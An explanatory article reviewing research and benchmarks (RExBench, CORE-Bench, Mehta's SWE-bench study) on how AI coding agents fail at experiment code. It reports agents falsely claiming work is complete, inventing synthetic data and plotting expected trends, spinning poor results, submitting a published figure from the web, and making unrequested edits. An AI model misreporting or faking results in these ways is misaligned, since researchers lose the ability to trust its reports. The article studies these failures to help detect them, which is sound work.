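# How AI coding agents fail in research code: false claims of success, silent errors and faults that are hard to locate

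## How agents run experiments, and three ways the work goes wrong

A coding agent is a language model (a program that generates text in response to text) that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it stops or someone stops it. Companies built most of these agents for software development, but researchers now also use them to write and run machine-learning experiments and other scientific code. *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes in detail how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, used agents for its own experiments over several months.

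Research code is meant to answer questions whose answers nobody knows beforehand. Agents make mistakes in it, as people do, and some are unusually hard to catch. An agent may report that it has finished when it has not. Its code may run to the end but compute the wrong thing. When a result is wrong, both the agent and the person relying on it may struggle to find the cause.

### The agent's loop

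A coding agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. Some companies call the scaffold a "harness". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as a shell that executes commands, and sends all of this to the model as one long text. The model then either requests a tool call ("list the files in this folder") or writes a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold executes the command, appends the output to the text and sends the text back to the model. One request can set off hundreds of these cycles. They end when the model writes a message without requesting another tool call, which returns control to the user.

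In an experiment, the cycles usually consist of reading the existing code, editing a training script, running it, inspecting the resulting numbers or error messages, and reporting. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a rival agent, groups the same activity into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that the model decides what each step requires. The model can therefore verify its results, and usually should, but the basic loop does not enforce this. Bolin gives "I added the architecture.md you asked for" as a typical closing message, and such a message ends the turn whether or not the file exists.

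According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops an ordinary loop when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. Users can also choose a stricter loop by writing a condition that a second model checks each time the agent tries to stop. The agent continues until the condition holds or it reaches a turn limit. Anthropic recommends conditions that a program can check, such as the number of tests passed or a score above a threshold. Such conditions should help when an agent stops too early, but much less when the score is wrong, because an inflated accuracy can also pass the threshold.

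The other limit on the loop is the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can handle in one query, including both what it receives and what it writes. Instructions, earlier messages, file contents and command outputs all take up this space. A training script that prints a line every few seconds can fill much of it. When the window is nearly full, both Codex and Claude Code replace the conversation with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost at that point, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold loads in every session. An agent can also lose information by delegating part of a job to a subagent, which has its own context window and returns a summary without its tool calls.

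Some of the information an agent needs never enters its context window. According to Goodfire, a software developer can often add a feature knowing only the current state of the code, whereas a research project depends on old chat threads, abandoned ideas, and intuitions that collaborators developed over weeks. An agent that opens the project folder sees none of this unless someone has written it down there.

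### Why research code is harder to check

In product software, a developer can usually write a test for what a program should do with a given input, and an agent can revise its code until the tests pass, though such tests still miss many silent faults. Goodfire's researchers found no equivalent of these tests for experiments. Their agents had trouble deciding when an experiment was complete, whether its result was correct, when to accept a negative result and when to distrust a very good one.

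Chance adds to the difficulty. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting values and the order of the training examples, and a number called a seed fixes them. Different seeds give somewhat different scores, so a careful researcher uses several and reports the spread of scores. Edwards, Lee and colleagues (2025) account for this variation in *RExBench*, a benchmark that asks agents to extend the code of published AI papers. For each task whose results vary, they ran an expert's solution with five seeds and accepted an agent's result if it fell within two standard deviations of the expert's mean. This check requires an expert's solution. A researcher with a new question has at most a baseline, an existing method to compare with the new one, which doesn't show what the new method should score.

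Repetition is also expensive and slow. Edwards and colleagues used only fairly small experiments, but their longest expert solution still took about six hours to run. Running a job that size with five seeds would take one machine about thirty hours. Understandably, people and agents try a shortened run first, and that run can end up replacing the full experiment.

In research code, a faulty training script usually still returns a number. In 2019, well before coding agents, Andrej Karpathy wrote in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* that a network with wrong settings throws an error only if the programmer is lucky, and that "most of the time it will train but silently work a bit worse." Training reduces the network's error on whatever data and objective the code supplies, so it often makes some progress even when the data or objective is wrong.

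Professional engineers write such faults too. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for checking training spread over many processors, reproduces 11 silent bugs from the public issue pages of two widely used libraries, Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine. The tool also found three new bugs, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. There is no general test for silent bugs. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that what counts as a correct output depends on the function, its input and its context, so somebody has to design a check for each case.

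Many of the faults are outside the model, where a researcher may not think to look. *torchtest2* (2026) examines 28 reproduced bug reports for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Thirteen raise a visible error, six are questions rather than bugs, and nine are silent. A tool that tests only the model cannot catch six of the nine silent bugs. In one of those six, the code shuffles the inputs and their labels independently, so examples end up with one another's labels, but the script still runs. These numbers are small, and they cover only silent bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

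### An invented example

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to train a binary classifier using five random seeds and report the accuracy on a test set of 1,000 items, none of which should appear in the training data. The example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The agent writes the script and runs it once, with one seed, in debug mode, a shortened setting for checking whether the code works. It sees an accuracy of 82% and reports that the five-seed job is done. The log file, where the script records its settings and scores, contains only one seed.

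There is a second problem, which the log does not show. Of the 1,000 test items, 400 also occur in the training data. The model gets all 400 right, since it has already seen the answers, and it gets 70% of the other 600 right, which is 420 items. The script adds these together:

reported accuracy = (400 + 420) / 1,000 = 82%

The model's accuracy on unseen items is 70%. Nothing crashes, and 82% is a believable score for a task like this. If a baseline scored 75% on a clean test set, the new method would appear seven points better, when the model the agent trained is actually five points worse.

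Running all five seeds in full, as requested, would not have solved this, because every run would have used the same data files and benefited from the same 400 repeated items. The five scores would probably have been inflated by similar amounts. Running several seeds shows how much a result varies by chance, but it does not reveal an error that all the runs share, and a narrow spread might even make the wrong figure look more trustworthy. We also can't tell from the debug run what five full runs would have scored, because 70% is the true accuracy of only the one model that the agent trained.

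### False completion claims

A false completion claim is a report that work is finished or successful when it is incomplete or has failed. In the example, the agent claims that the five-seed job is done.

Researchers define false claims by agents in slightly different ways, which affects what they count. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines "false success" as a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the actual state of the system it works on, such as when an agent announces a refund that is not in the database. The opposite is "honest failure", where the agent acknowledges that it could not do the task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) instead defines overclaiming as asserting, in the final response, an action or level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts.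 An example is claiming to have read a file that the agent never opened.

Both definitions cover the claim about five seeds, because four of the runs never took place and the transcript shows this. They differ on the 82%. If a benchmark's checker had the correct result, Advani's comparison would mark the task as failed and the claim of success as false. Under Smyth and colleagues' definition, the figure itself would not be an overclaim, because the script did print 82%.

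The quality of a report is also separate from the quality of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) observes that an agent can describe an unfinished task accurately and can describe successful work inaccurately. If the agent in the example had written "one debug run, one seed, 82%", it would not have made a false claim of completion, but the 82% would still be wrong.

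### Silent semantic errors

A silent semantic error occurs when code runs without crashing but computes something other than what its author or user intended. For example, the classifier script computes accuracy over a mix of seen and unseen items, but the researcher wanted only unseen items. Edwards and colleagues make much the same distinction between "explicit" errors, where an agent's code fails to execute, and "implicit" errors, where it executes but the outcome is wrong.

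*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) defines a narrower measure with a confusingly similar name, silent *semantic failure*. It occurs when an agent submits a patch (a set of code changes) on all five attempts at a task and none of the patches passes the project's tests. The failure is "silent" because no crash or empty patch alerts anyone, and "semantic" because the patches are well formed but wrong in meaning. The classifier example doesn't qualify, since it has neither repeated attempts nor a test suite.

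The same piece of work can have both a false completion claim, which is in the agent's report, and a silent semantic error, which is in the code. Yang and colleagues describe a user whose database had missing tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist, but the same errors came back when the user restarted the server. The agent's routine was discarding every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. The agent found this fault only after the user objected. Its claim may well have been sincere, in the limited sense that it had not yet found anything to contradict it, but it had not tested the claim.

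Deliberately gaming a score is a separate failure. Goodfire describes agents that "shortcut", for example by generating synthetic data when they cannot download the real dataset, then plotting the trend they would have expected. The company distinguishes this from "p-hacking", its term for putting a positive spin on poor results, and from "eureka-ing", where an agent mistakes a bug for a breakthrough, for example by accepting 100% accuracy at face value. These are practitioners' observations without counts, but the distinctions are useful. If the agent in the example had copied 400 test items into the training data to raise its score, the script would print the same 82%. Only the transcript could help tell the two cases apart, and even that might not be enough. This is a good reason to define false claims as Smyth and colleagues do, without inferring intent.

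### Faults that are hard to locate

Fault localisation means finding which part of the code, data, configuration or test causes a wrong result. Suppose the researcher in the example doubts the 82%. The log shows two possible causes, the single seed and the debug setting. Both are real defects, but fixing them does not remove the overlap between the data files. Somebody may have prepared those files months earlier, and the agent may never have compared them, although a simple search for items common to both would reveal the overlap. Faults can also offset each other, so that fixing one makes the score look worse.

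When agents' code in RExBench ran but gave the wrong outcome, Edwards and colleagues could not always find the reason, even though they included the experts who had written the correct solutions. Part of the difficulty was "over-editing", in which agents changed flags or prompts unrelated to the request or added faulty exception handling (code that catches errors so that a program can keep running). These edits gave the researchers more places to search for the fault.

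A fault becomes harder to find as time passes. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,794 recorded attempts by command-line coding agents, finds that failures typically begin early and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) concludes that an agent builds all its later work on the mistakes it does not notice. In the classifier project, the researcher might choose the next model because it beats 82%, or abandon a sound one because it reaches only 74%.

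People disagree about what went wrong in a failed attempt even when they have the full record of it. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorts 1,100 unsuccessful runs of coding agents into five types of failure, one of which is failed fault localisation. The reviewers agreed on 784 of the runs, or 71%.

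## Benchmarks that compare agents' results with an expert's

Reviewers can often settle whether an agent failed by comparing its result with an expert's, even though they may disagree about why it failed. In these benchmarks, an expert does the task first, the agent does it without seeing the expert's solution, and a program compares the two results. RExBench, by Edwards and colleagues, is especially informative about research code because its tasks are experiments whose code nobody had published, and its results show separately how often the agents' code ran and how often it gave the right answer.

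### How RExBench works

Edwards and colleagues took 12 published papers, most of them about language models, and chose an extension for each. The WinoDict task, for example, extends a paper that tested whether a language model can learn an invented word from a definition in its prompt. The extension replaces the invented words with existing English words to find out whether a word's old meaning interferes with the new one. The agent has to draw words from three frequency groups, inflect them to fit each sentence, run the experiment for each group and save the results in three files. Other tasks retrain a model without early stopping (ending training once progress stalls) or repeat an experiment with a different model.

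For each task, a specialist confirmed that the original code reproduced the paper's results, then wrote a solution and recorded its output. At least one other author checked the solution. The agent receives the paper, the original code and a written instruction, and returns a patch. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs the code for up to 12 hours. Edwards and colleagues keep the expert solutions in private repositories, so a model should not have seen them in training.

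If a task involves no randomness, an attempt succeeds only if its numbers match the expert's exactly. On other tasks, the result must fall within two standard deviations of the expert's mean over five seeds. Five scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, a correct solution run with a new seed would fall outside this range about one time in seven. However, Edwards and colleagues fixed the seeds wherever they could, and they report seeing no correct solution fail and no incorrect one pass.

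They tested 12 agents, made by combining six models with two scaffolds, and gave each agent five attempts at every task, for a total of 60 attempts per task. With OpenHands, the model could read files, issue commands and revise its edits over many steps. With aider, it had to write the whole change in one go. To control how long the attempts took, they did not let the agents execute Python in either scaffold, a restriction few researchers would impose in their own work. An agent could therefore search and edit the code, but it could not run its own training script or even a short test.

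### Executed code and correct results

OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet did best of the 12 agents. Its code executed without an error in 41 of 60 attempts (68%) and gave the right result in 20 (33%). The other 21 attempts that executed, about half, gave a wrong result, so error-free execution was little evidence that a result was right.

Edwards and colleagues publish the rates for every task, which give these counts for the six OpenHands agents:

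| Model | Executed, of 60 attempts | Right | Executed but wrong | Wrong, as a share of executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 41 | 20 | 21 | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 37 | 16 | 21 | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27 | 16 | 11 | 41% |
| o4-mini | 22 | 5 | 17 | 77% |
| o1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Agents had less trouble finding the right files. On average, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 edited 76% of the files the expert edited. Agents failed more often when the expert's solution changed more lines of code, but the number of files in the project made no significant difference.

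Edwards and colleagues also repeated the experiment with two levels of hints. The first level indicates where to look, for instance by naming a function to edit or a file that describes the settings. The second adds a step-by-step outline of the expert's solution. The first level raised Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate from 33% to 43%, and the second did not change it further. GPT-5's success rate rose from 27% to 37% with the first level and to 43% with the second.

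Giving Claude 4 Sonnet the outline as well as first-level hints prevented some crashes. The number of attempts that executed rose from 41 to 47, but the number that were right stayed at 26.

More guidance could do harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a task about the board game Othello on all five attempts without hints, and again on all five with first-level hints. It was then given an outline that recommended a helper function, which it could not use correctly although it had written the same logic itself. All five attempts with the outline ran but gave wrong results. Claude 4 Sonnet used the same function successfully every time, so the hint was sound.

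### Crashes and silent errors

In RExBench, explicit errors, or crashes, included invalid settings, missing files, empty patches and experiments that ran out of time. A program could classify these using the logs. In an implicit error, the code runs but the output is wrong. Someone had to read all of an agent's edits to explain such an error, so the researchers did this only for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 in OpenHands.

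About two thirds of the implicit errors were in the logic of the code. The rest were wrong values, such as an incorrect setting or an index that pointed to the wrong item in a list. The researchers judged that 16 of the errors would be easy to debug with a small local fix, 4 would need changes to the logic in one place, and 4 would need revisions across the code. But they made these judgements after they had found the cause, and an easy fix does not help a researcher who does not know that the result is wrong.

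In one task, the agents had to change sentences in a way that no human language does. Both agents misused a class for representing sentence structure, which raised an error. Their error-handling code caught it and returned the structure from the original paper, so the script finished without running the new experiment. In another task, GPT-5 misread the output of a library that measures how complicated a program is. Its code set the complexity to zero whenever it found no function to measure, and the final numbers were identical to those in the original paper. A researcher could easily mistake this for a negative result.

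These two cases also show how such an error might pass RExBench's own check. If an extension's true effect is tiny, code that leaves the experiment unchanged can produce a number inside the accepted range. Edwards and colleagues saw no such case, but a researcher comparing a new method with a baseline would do well to confirm that the method was switched on.

Unrequested edits caused many of the medium and hard errors. The WinoDict instruction, for example, tells the agent to keep everything else in the repository unchanged, but Edwards and colleagues conclude that such instructions aren't enough. Claude 4 Sonnet changed an extra field in a settings file that was part of the input to one experiment. GPT-5 changed the path of an output file, so the evaluation script couldn't find the results. GPT-5's calculation may have been correct, so an implicit error in RExBench isn't always a silent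 semantic error.

### Do stronger models make more silent errors?

Edwards and colleagues observe that better models produced more implicit errors, and report 6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands. They do not specify which attempts these figures cover in the main text or the appendix with further observations. In the results without hints, the counts are 11 and 21. They also graded a total of 24 errors for difficulty, but those came from Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 together.

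By either count, the newer Claude model made more silent errors than the older one, but it was not necessarily more prone to them. A script that crashes never produces a result, so any other mistakes in it stay hidden. When a model's code crashes less often, more of its mistakes can show up as wrong numbers.

The results for individual tasks support this explanation. On four of the 12 tasks, every attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet crashed. Claude 4 Sonnet's code executed ten times on those four tasks, and all ten results were wrong. On the other eight tasks, each model had 11 attempts that executed but gave wrong results. The increase in wrong results from 11 to 21 therefore comes entirely from the four tasks on which the older model never produced a result.

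The pattern also does not hold across all six models. The share of executed attempts that were wrong was highest for o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which solved none of the tasks. Small differences between models mean little, because there were only 12 tasks and attempts at the same task often fail together (Mehta measured this directly with repeated runs). Even so, an agent that crashes less but is still often wrong requires more checking of the results it returns, because a researcher can see a crash but may miss a wrong result.

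The researchers later added Claude 4.5 Opus. In OpenHands, its success rate was 42% without hints, 62% with first-level hints and 50% with the full outline. Without hints, its code executed in 70% of attempts, barely more than Claude 4 Sonnet's. One row of the published results must contain an error, since it lists successes for a task on which no attempt executed. On the other 11 tasks, Claude 4.5 Opus was right more often than Claude 4 Sonnet and did not make more silent errors. Of its 42 attempts that executed, 20 were wrong, compared with 21 of 39 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

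None of these scores measures how an agent would do if it could run its code. Many crashes would disappear, because the agent would discover problems such as a missing file the first time it ran the script. The effect on silent errors is harder to guess. The agent might notice an implausible number, or it might stop as soon as the script produced a number.

### Reproducing a result from existing code

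CORE-Bench tests agents that can execute code, but on an easier problem, because the agent does not have to devise or implement a new experiment. It receives a paper's code and data, gets the code to work, and answers questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy or the label of the highest line in a plot.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested 20 agents on a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 with the CORE-Agent scaffold, and several agents using GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4 solved 38. Twelve agents also scored between 84% and 100% on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Rerunning a paper's working code and reading off the answer is close to a solved problem for recent models.

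Scores also depended on the scaffold. With the same medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 95% in Codex and 51% in CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to classify all 56 failures among ten of the agents by cause. Thirty ended in a timeout, a missing software package or no answer, all of which a user would notice. In 18, the agent reported a number from the wrong metric or computation, and 14 of these came from CORE-Agent. The remaining eight included mistakes in reading plots, rounding and formatting.

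Some of the wrong answers would look convincing in a report. On one task, GPT-5.4 computed four versions of a score correctly and then submitted the wrong one. On another, the links to the data were broken. The agent could have repaired them but instead searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from a different experimental condition.

When an agent found the cause of a broken program's failure and made a targeted fix, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% when it abandoned the original code and wrote its own. The gap was almost the same on the 26 tasks where both kinds of attempt occurred, which suggests that it doesn't arise mainly because agents rewrite code more often on hard tasks. The numbers are small for each task, but the advice to repair the original code seems sensible, since every rewritten step is another chance to compute something different.

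The agents' confidence did not help identify their wrong answers. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each of several repeated attempts. The agents were right 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. The agents appear to have judged their work by the errors they could see, since their confidence fell as more commands failed, even though the number of failed commands was unrelated to success.

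CORE-Bench also uses projects that tend to be easier to reproduce than most. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that its tasks come from CodeOcean, a site that hosts research code in ready-to-run packages. In some fields, by contrast, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even when the original code and data are available. Another benchmark, REPRO-Bench, includes papers with weak reproducibility and requires agents to judge whether the main findings hold up.

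### Partial credit and separate scores

Other benchmarks give the agent a paper and ask for the code. PaperBench uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, and breaks each replication into many small requirements. According to *ReproAgent* (2026), which tests a new agent on a version called PaperBench Code-Dev, graders check whether the code implements the paper's methods and protocols, and working code alone does not earn full marks. The score for each paper is the weighted sum of the marks for its requirements.

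Such a score is useful for comparing agents, but a researcher cannot use it to decide whether to trust a particular result. An agent may lose the same few points for omitting a plot as for a mistake in the training objective that makes every number wrong. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) is stricter and treats each target in a paper separately. The agent must record evidence for a target before marking it as matched, because its final message alone is not enough.

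*PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics papers, separates the quality of the code from the accuracy of its output. The overall score is

S = 0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

where "data" measures how closely the agent's numbers match reference data from the original publication. An agent with full marks for everything except the numbers, and none for those, would still score 0.40. To prevent such a case from counting as a success, the benchmark also requires more than 0.9 on every one of the four parts. Published averages can hide this distinction, so it's worth checking whether a reported figure is an average score or a share of successful attempts.

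ResearchCodeBench tests whether models can write the code for new ideas from recent machine-learning papers. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), it has 212 tasks, and the best score is 37.3%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model dates from 2025, so newer models would probably score higher.

In *NatureBench* (2026), agents work on the same scientific problem as a published paper and try to match or beat its best score. They don't have to reproduce the expert's result, which leaves room for a better method but removes the upper limit on an acceptable score. RExBench, by contrast, would reject a score that is too high as well as one that is too low. A benchmark that rewards high scores has to keep its test data out of the agent's reach, or an inflated result like the 82% in the classifier example could be mistaken for progress.

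### When the expert's answer is a poor standard

All of these comparisons depend on the reference answer being correct. Nadgir and colleagues reviewed the original 45 tasks at CORE-Bench's hardest level and found errors in 15. In one, the question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the stored answer was the lowest. Others had several defensible answers or relied on data that was no longer online. Most of these errors surfaced only once agents could finish the tasks and were marked wrong for correct answers.

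The reviewers also found 20 tasks, four of them among the 15, in which an agent could get the right answer without reproducing anything. For example, it could guess the label of the blue line in a plot from the plotting library's usual order of colours, or count the rows in an existing file. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar leaks in CORE-Bench's easy and medium tasks, where plotting code and results files often contained the answers. In total, the reviewers found that 31 of the 45 hardest tasks needed correction or removal, which casts some doubt on scores from before the repair.

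Benchmarks also differ in how wide a range of results they accept. CORE-Bench uses a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. With five reference runs, this interval extends about three standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with two in RExBench. A wider range rejects fewer correct solutions but accepts more faulty ones whose errors change the score only slightly.

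One RExBench task asks agents to repeat an experiment on reasoning with Llama 3.1, an openly available model. No agent solved it with either scaffold at any level of hints. With the full outline, all 15 attempts by Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus in OpenHands produced code that ran but gave a wrong result. The agents may share a misunderstanding, or the task may depend on a detail that the instruction leaves open. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. A second author checked every expert solution in RExBench, but so many wrong results from code that ran would justify another check of this task.

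A published number is an even weaker reference. Nadgir and colleagues also ran a study in which five people tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent, and the only reference answers were the papers' own results. One paper reports a score of 30.26 for a Basque language model. At least one attempt produced a score for that model, but none matched the paper's. The error could be in the paper, its code or the attempts. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) instead uses reports from human teams that tested a paper's claim again with new data. These reports are a better standard for judging whether a finding is true, but each reference answer requires a whole replication project, and the benchmark has 39 such answers.

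In more open-ended research, there may be no single number to compare. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that explains how the parts of a language model work together on a task. The agent ran its own experiments and wrote a description of each part. A second model judged whether these descriptions matched the ones human experts had published. Across six tasks, the agent looked competitive with the experts.

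Some of the disagreements should perhaps not have counted against the agent. Researchers had described one part of a small model as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested this on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this part differently from the researchers would still lose marks.

Agreement with the experts was also hard to interpret, because Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could recite the published answer to one of the tasks without running any experiment. Haklay and colleagues tested how much this mattered by mixing the agent's experimental results with scrambled versions of them. The agent's accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled part exceeded 70%, so memory alone could not explain its performance. Below that level its accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because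 it remembered the answer or because it could still see the pattern. RExBench guards against this kind of memorisation by keeping its solutions private, which a benchmark of published findings cannot do.

Comparing final answers also doesn't show how the agent reached them. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, the agent did no better overall than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run follow-up experiments. The researchers regard the ability to test and revise a hypothesis as a real advantage, but it did not count towards the scores. In RExBench, too, an agent that checked its work carefully receives the same mark as one that happened to guess the right setting.

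Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that needs no expert answer. If two parts of a model do the same job, swapping their internal weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They measured the change for every pair and scored each grouping by whether parts in the same group were more alike than parts in different groups. The experts' groupings scored well above random ones, and the agent's average score fell between the two. On some tasks, the agent's best attempt beat the experts. The measure agreed with expert groupings to some extent on four of the five tasks tested, and hardly at all on the fifth. It tests only whether the parts in a group behave alike, so an agent could group them correctly, describe their function wrongly and still get a high score.

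## Repeated runs that give the same wrong answer

A researcher without an expert's result for comparison can have an agent do the same task several times and check whether the answers agree. This works well if the agent makes different mistakes on different attempts, but repeated attempts, like the five seeds in the classifier example, do not reveal a mistake that they all share. Mehta gave coding agents each task five times to measure how often they failed on every attempt.

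### Submitting a patch and fixing the bug

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Mehta chose ten problems from each of five projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the astronomy library Astropy. The agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the developers fixed it, and has to write a patch. It does not see the tests used to evaluate the patch. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the patch has not broken anything else.

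Four models attempted every task five times, or 250 attempts each. They used the same simple scaffold, which allowed up to 250 steps per attempt. Mehta recorded a submit rate, the share of attempts that ended with a non-empty patch, and a resolve rate, the share whose patch passed all the tests.

| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Tasks with five wrong patches | Silent semantic failure rate | Average steps |
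|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% | 78.5 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% | 10.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% | 28.6 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but more than half of its patches failed the tests. Gemini submitted least often and still had a higher resolve rate than GPT-5, though the gap is small enough that a different set of 50 tasks might reverse it.

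Mehta argues that companies using agents rarely have a trustworthy test for each fix, so they track how often the agent submits one instead of how often the fix is correct. A researcher running a new experiment also tends to lack a trustworthy test.

The silent semantic failure rate (SSFR) is the share of a model's failed attempts that come from tasks on which it submitted five patches and none passed:

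SSFR = (number of such tasks × 5) / all failed attempts

GPT-5 had 19 such tasks, which account for 95 failed attempts. It resolved 44.4% of its 250 attempts and therefore failed 139:

SSFR = (19 × 5) / 139 = 95 / 139 ≈ 68%

The other 44 failures were on tasks that GPT-5 solved at least once. GPT-5 always submitted a patch, so its 19 silent failures are all the tasks it never solved in five tries.

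Gemini's rate is low partly because it submitted nothing in some attempts. On one task from the plotting library Matplotlib, it used all 250 steps of every attempt to repeat the same search and reading commands, and never edited a file. This kind of failure is easy to notice because there is no patch to mistake for a fix. The measure is also somewhat fragile, since a single attempt without a patch excludes a task from the count even if the other four patches are wrong.

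### Why agreement is weak evidence

If each of GPT-5's attempts had failed independently, with the same 55.6% chance on every task, all five would have failed on about 5% of tasks (0.556⁵), or fewer than three out of 50. In fact, all five failed on 19. Much of this clustering must come from differences in difficulty between tasks, but an agent that has failed a task four times will still probably fail it a fifth time, and five finished attempts are much weaker evidence than five independent attempts would be.

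In one Astropy task, Claude and GPT-5 misread the task in the same way, and all ten of their patches failed. Astropy silently converted a certain kind of array to a special type when a user added it to a table, and the developers fixed this by deleting the conversion. Both models took the task to be adding a warning about a future change while keeping the current behaviour. Claude spent 30 to 50 steps on this warning in each attempt, and GPT-5 spent about seven. Library developers often issue a warning before they change how something behaves, so a reviewer might well have approved one of these patches.

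The textual overlap between a model's wrong patches for the same task averaged between 0.18 and 0.39, depending on the model, which is lower than Mehta's description of them as "nearly identical" suggests. Patches for unrelated tasks had an overlap of 0.01, but this is a weak comparison because any two patches for the same task, right or wrong, are likely to touch the same files and functions.

It is fairer to compare the silent failures with the same model's patches across all tasks. The average similarity across all tasks was 0.29 for GPT-5 and 0.31 for Llama 4, slightly higher than the 0.27 and 0.26 for their silent failures. For Claude it was lower, at 0.13 compared with 0.18. Mehta may have calculated the two sets of figures slightly differently, but there is no sign in them that similarity separates wrong patches from right ones. The Astropy example is better evidence of a repeated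 misreading than these averages.

Different models also failed on the same tasks. All four models failed eight of the 50 tasks on every attempt, and seven tasks were silent failures for at least three models. Mehta calls these "interpretation traps", because the obvious reading of the problem leads away from the real fix. The published overlap between GPT-5 and Llama 4 implies that Llama 4 shared 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent failures. Llama 4 failed silently on so many tasks that about 12 or 13 would overlap by chance, so the excess is real but modest. Another 16 tasks were silent failures for only one model. A second model will therefore sometimes expose an error that the first would repeat on further attempts.

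Several attempts are more useful when there is a way to identify the right one. Using the tests to pick the best of three attempts raises GPT-5's success rate from 44% to 58% and Claude's from 65% to 74%. Without the tests, a researcher has to decide which of the three answers to believe.

### Prompts, needless edits and warning signs

If silent failures come from misreading the task, asking the agent to think about the task first might prevent them. Mehta tested this in 750 further attempts. When Mehta prompted the agents to state their understanding of the bug and their plan before editing anything, Claude's resolve rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. When Mehta prompted GPT-5 to write and run a small failing test first, its rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%. Each change equals one to four attempts out of 250. The study could have missed an improvement of a few percentage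 points, but probably not a large one.

Mehta suggests that writing a test uses up the agent's budget on hard tasks. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, since GPT-5 averaged only 17 of its 250 available steps with this prompt. A simpler explanation is that an agent that misreads the bug writes a test based on the same misreading. In the Astropy example, such an agent would test whether a warning appears, and its patch would pass.

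The second prompt reduced GPT-5's silent failures from 19 tasks to 16. But GPT-5 also ended six attempts without a patch, and that may be the only reason some tasks no longer counted as silent failures.

Mehta also tested whether agents notice when there is nothing to fix. For ten tasks, the code already contained the developers' patch, but the agent still received the original bug report. Ideally, the agent would try to reproduce the bug, find that it no longer occurs, and submit nothing. Each model made 50 attempts and submitted a patch in 60% to 90% of them, depending on the model. GPT-5 left the code alone most often, in 40% of its attempts.

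Ten tasks is a small sample, and a bug report strongly implies that there is a bug. Any non-empty patch also counts as a mistake, so the figures could include harmless additions such as an extra test. Even so, researchers quite often create this situation when a disappointing score makes them suspect a bug and they ask an agent to find it. If the code was correct, an agent that always changes something could turn a sound negative result into a false positive.

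A program can detect some failures without running any tests. Mehta flagged attempts in which the agent repeated the same sequence of three commands at least three times. This caught all five tasks on which Gemini never submitted a patch, with no false alarms for Claude or GPT-5. The check takes little compute and can be used to stop a stuck agent, but a missing patch is already easy to see.

The available signal for silent failures was much weaker. They tended to occur in shorter attempts, but the correlation was −0.26, so length accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The correlation may also partly reflect differences between the models, because GPT-5 and Llama 4 took the fewest steps and had the most silent failures. An unusually short attempt may deserve a closer look, but a long one offers little reassurance, as Claude's 30 to 50 steps on the Astropy task show.

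### When the tests are wrong

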